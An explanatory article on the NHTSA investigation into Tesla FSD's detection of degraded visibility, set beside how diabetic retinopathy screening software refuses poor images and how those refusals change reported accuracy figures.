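In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the changes affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

A chime can reach a driver who is looking in a mirror or at a phone, while a silent message works only once the driver looks at the screen. In the braking example, the car travels another 30 metres for every second before the driver looks. But drivers learn to ignore a chime that often sounds when glare is harmless. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public, and it could have been responding to false alarms, complaints or something else.

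NHTSA wants Tesla to sort the alerts in each crash into visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver never receives. The monitor can recognise a degraded view and log it without the car warning the driver, so an engineer who counted logged detections as successes would overstate the monitor's value. NHTSA also asked whether drivers can swipe an alert away or turn it off.

Tesla also monitors the driver, since 2024 mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the owner's manual says that this function does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Glare from a low sun can therefore impair the road-facing cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that disable the attention check. A calculation that treats the cameras and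 the attention check as independent safeguards would be too optimistic.

### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla presented "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates camera glare problems. However, the method uses raw sensor data, which cannot restore detail in saturated pixels or recover light that fog or dust has scattered out of its path.

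NHTSA asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it in reduced visibility, and whether it would have helped in each of the crashes. It also asked whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of photon counting. If photon counting let the detector find more objects in glare, some warnings would be unnecessary and the adjustment would make sense. But if the improvement were smaller than Tesla believed, the driver would lose the warning while the detector kept missing vehicles.

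During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla had also submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency requested the related messages, reports and test records, and the original source of any data. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The title is not evidence of this, since a proposal that later tests contradicted could have the same title.

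Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He told Electrek privately that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

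Musk's argument could be right for average driving if an ordinary radar produced many false echoes that the software could not reject. It is weaker in fog, which affects radar much less than cameras. The monitor could also use radar data without that data controlling the car. A steady radar echo from a vehicle that the cameras don't detect is a reason to warn the driver, even if the radar is considered too unreliable to trigger braking.

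### Tesla's position and its answers

Tesla's main defence is that FSD requires supervision. It says that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters), and it states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Drivers can also recognise fog or low sun through the windscreen without a monitor to alert them.

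Drivers cannot see the road through FSD's cameras. A driver using a sun visor may have a good view of the car ahead while that part of the camera image is saturated. If FSD keeps its speed and shows no alert, the driver may reasonably conclude that it is working properly. NHTSA similarly suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

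Tesla's advertising weakens the defence. NHTSA's letter lists 15 statements and videos, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The answers on recognition times, the yellow alert and the failsafe's error counts were still due in August. In the earlier stage, NHTSA (2024) had given Tesla about six extra weeks, until 31 January 2025, to describe its warnings and alerts.

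Much of this information may never become public. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep marked material from the preliminary evaluation confidential permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a reply that has no public version because the confidentiality request covers all of it. NHTSA may therefore be able to calculate the monitor's miss rate while outside researchers cannot.

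As of late November 2026, news reports had mentioned no ruling and no public answer from Tesla to the July letter. They did report other crashes, but these do not automatically belong with the nine. On 13 October, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

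Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The intervention rate covers all kinds of driving, so it does not show how often the visibility monitor recognises fog. Tesla also says that attention monitoring now works more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Visibility warnings need to come earlier in those profiles because the car is moving faster and the driver may be less attentive.

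### What vehicle rules require of impaired sensors

The strictest rule on this point, UN Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road. It requires the system to detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. After a request to take over, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins an emergency stop, unless there is a severe failure. At 30 metres per second, the car would cover 300 metres in that time, so the system has to keep driving safely while it waits. The regulation does not set a minimum share of foggy or dazzling scenes that the system must recognise.

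UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that, like FSD, require the driver to keep watching the road. It requires manufacturers to describe the conditions that limit the system, and the system to tell the driver when it detects that it has reached such a limit. In the hardest case, the system does not recognise the glare and gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem. The regulation does not apply in the United States, where all nine crashes happened.

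The US standard on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, will apply to new light vehicles from 2029. It requires the braking system to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to show a warning light when it finds one. The braking tests exclude fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun, so a car can pass them all without anyone measuring whether its warning light comes on in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating at Tesla.

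## Eye screening systems that refuse poor images

Software that only searches for signs of diabetic eye disease will find none in either a healthy eye or a photograph too dark or blurred to show any. A car's detector has the same problem in fog.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best if a clinic finds the damage early. Nurses or technicians therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a specialist or a program looks for small bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A "no disease" result corresponds to a detector's empty output.

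In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system to make this diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. (Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to the 2026 review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.) IDx-DR has three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, and insufficient quality. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), one algorithm checks four photographs, two of each eye, for focus, exposure, colour balance and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If they fail, the system gives no diagnosis, and the operator learns whether the framing or the image quality was at fault. Only photographs that pass go to a second algorithm, which looks for disease.

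A quality check for retinal photographs is easier to design than one for road images, because every retina contains vessels that should be visible. *Clinical validation of a smartphone-based retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2023) counts a photograph as gradable if at least 80% of it is visible and graders can assess the vessels as far as their third branching. These fine vessels are reference targets in the same part of the image as the disease, and blur probably hides them about as easily as it hides small signs of damage.

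### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software refused the photographs, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the same eyes. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's result.

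Only 64.7% of participants passed the image quality check on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed pupil-dilating drops. The software eventually gave a diagnosis for 819 of the 852 participants with a completed expert grading (96.1%) and gave none for the other 33.

The experts found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 people. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without such disease, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model, which adjusts the specificity to account for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people with high blood sugar.

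### How refusals change the reported accuracy

These figures leave out the 33 people whose photographs the software refused. The experts had better images of their eyes and found disease in ten of them. The trial's accuracy therefore depends on how one counts refusals:

| Refusals counted as | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| "No disease" | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
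| "Disease" | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The middle row applies if nobody follows up the refused patients. Its sensitivity is below the trial's goal of 85%. The last row applies if every refused patient goes to a specialist, including the 23 who turn out not to need it. (Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but for a different gap in the data, the 40 participants without a completed expert grading.)

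In practice, some refused patients attend the follow-up appointment and others don't. Let *s* be the sensitivity on accepted photographs, *r* the share of people with disease whom the software refuses, and *a* the share of those people who then see a specialist. If the specialist misses nothing, the share of disease found is:

*s*(1 − *r*) + *ra*

In the trial, *r* was 10/208, or 4.8%, so whether refused patients saw a specialist could change the share of disease found by less than five percentage points. If *r* were 37%, screening with the same software would find 55% of the disease if no refused patients saw a specialist, 74% if half did and 92% if all did. Half may be realistic, since Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended.

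Many studies report only the first row. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, published in September 2026 with data from Liberia, also evaluates its software on gradable cases. As with the failure predictors for object detectors, accuracy on accepted images means little unless the study also reports the share of images accepted.

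### Google's system in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how refusals affected work at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's screening software. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that results for pictures that looked normal typically took one to two weeks. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

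Google's eye screening software rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or trying to edit the photographs. Editing adds no information about the retina, so at best it could get a picture past the check.

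Nurses were particularly frustrated when they thought a refused photograph showed a healthy eye. Their judgement had limits, because most felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to grade its severity. They also could not tell from a healthy-looking area whether a dark area beside it was healthy. Still, later data from India, described below, suggest that Google's software refuses many photographs that specialists can grade.

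Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed refused images together with the patient's medical records. Previously, the clinic had automatically referred every patient whose image the software refused. The change spared some patients an unnecessary journey without requiring the software to give a diagnosis.

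### Refusal rates in recent studies

More recent studies report refusal rates from below 1% to more than a third. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues checked Google's software after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. They drew a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken between 2019 and 2023. The software refused 947 of them, but specialists found only 596 ungradable. So at least 351 of the software's refusals, or 37%, were photographs that the specialists could grade.

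The clinics referred patients if the software refused the photograph of either eye, which protects patients but fills appointments. In the sample, the software refused more photographs than the 674 it graded as moderate or worse retinopathy. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality threshold to make the diagnoses more accurate, and that each institution could in principle adjust it.

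*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the system from the US trial on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not take usable pictures of 92 patients, and the software refused the photographs of another 228, so 36.6% got no result. Among patients with a result, the software's severity grade matched an ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of cases. Including the patients without a result lowered the match to 34.2%.

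The German study allowed no eye drops and no retakes of photographs the software had refused. The US trial would have had a similar failure rate under those rules, since about 35% of its participants failed on the first attempt. The photographer's experience also mattered. On a medical student's first day, the software could not analyse 46.9% of the student's cases. By the fourth day that share was zero, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

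A low refusal rate can mean that nearly all the images are good or that the quality check is missing poor ones. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that only 4 of 1,996 photographs in a Spanish programme were unusable, all because of cataracts. The photographers used one type of camera and identical lighting. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), software at an Indian health centre refused only 4 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 ungradable, and the software gave a diagnosis for 46 of those 50.

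| Setting | No result from the software | Retakes and eye drops |
|---|---:|---|
| US primary care | 3.9% of patients | Up to six attempts, with drops after three |
| German hospital | 36.6% of patients | No retakes after a refusal, no drops |
| Clinics in India | 20.9% of photographs | Up to three photographs per eye, then drops |
| Spanish programme | 0.2% of photographs | No drops |
| Indian health centre | 0.6% of eyes | Not given |

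The consequences for refused patients also varied. In the German hospital, an ophthalmologist examined nearly all patients two days later anyway, so a refusal made little difference to them. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* that patients in a New Zealand pilot might have to return for another session if their photographs were inadequate. The new camera operators found this highly stressful and needed several weeks of on-site support.

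### Are the refused patients more likely to have disease?

Refusals do not fall on people at random, so leaving them out can bias a study's sensitivity as well as make the study smaller. A cataract clouds the lens of the eye and spoils a photograph much as dirt on a camera lens does. In the German hospital, the software refused the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients whose cataract impaired the view into the right eye, compared with 26% of all patients. Google's software in India refused 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people.

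Retinopathy itself may make a refusal more likely, but this is less certain. The strongest evidence comes from Hunfeld and colleagues, who reported that staff could not obtain usable pictures of 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. For the right eye the share was 32%, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the US trial, 30% of refused participants had disease, against 24% of the rest. With only 33 refusals, the true share among refused participants could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, so the difference could be due to chance.

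Other studies found little or no difference. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) followed up 799 patients in a US programme who had ungradable images and then a full eye examination within a year. It concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them. The sample leaves out patients who never went for the examination, and 24% of those included had retinopathy of unspecified severity.

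The figures from India also do not show that the software refused severe cases more often than others. The software understaged 4 severe cases and had a sensitivity of 97.0%, which implies about 134 severe cases among the photographs it accepted. The specialists found 146, so the software probably refused about 12 of them, or 8%, compared with at least 9% of all the photographs that the specialists could grade. This comparison cannot include severe disease in photographs that nobody could grade.

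Patients whose images are refused still need an examination, whatever their exact risk of retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012), in which people graded the images, traced 3,567 patients whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. An ungradable image can also be a sign of cataract. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), 69% of 412 ungradable images came from eyes with a clouded lens, and 37 eyes needed urgent cataract surgery.

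### A retaken photograph and a moving car

If an object detector had a third output for images too poor to judge, as suggested earlier, its developers could calculate recall both with refusals excluded and with them counted as misses. The Indian health centre's results show why they would need to test the quality check separately, on images that people have judged unusable.

The clinic's response to a refusal is harder for a car to copy. Even after some practice, the German medical student took 137 seconds to photograph both eyes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers more than 4 kilometres in that time. A clinic can also refer the patient to a specialist, and a few days' delay usually does little harm. The nearest equivalent in a car with driver assistance is the driver, who may have only a few seconds to react.

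A clinic can also find out later whether a refusal concealed disease. In the US trial, experts had better images of the same eyes, which showed that ten of the 33 refused participants had disease. A car driving through fog normally records each stretch of road only once, so its developers need a separate sensor or a test track to learn what the camera missed.

A car also processes far more images. At 30 frames per second, even the Spanish programme's 0.2% refusal rate would mean a refused frame about every 17 seconds if refusals were evenly spread, too often for the car to stop each time.
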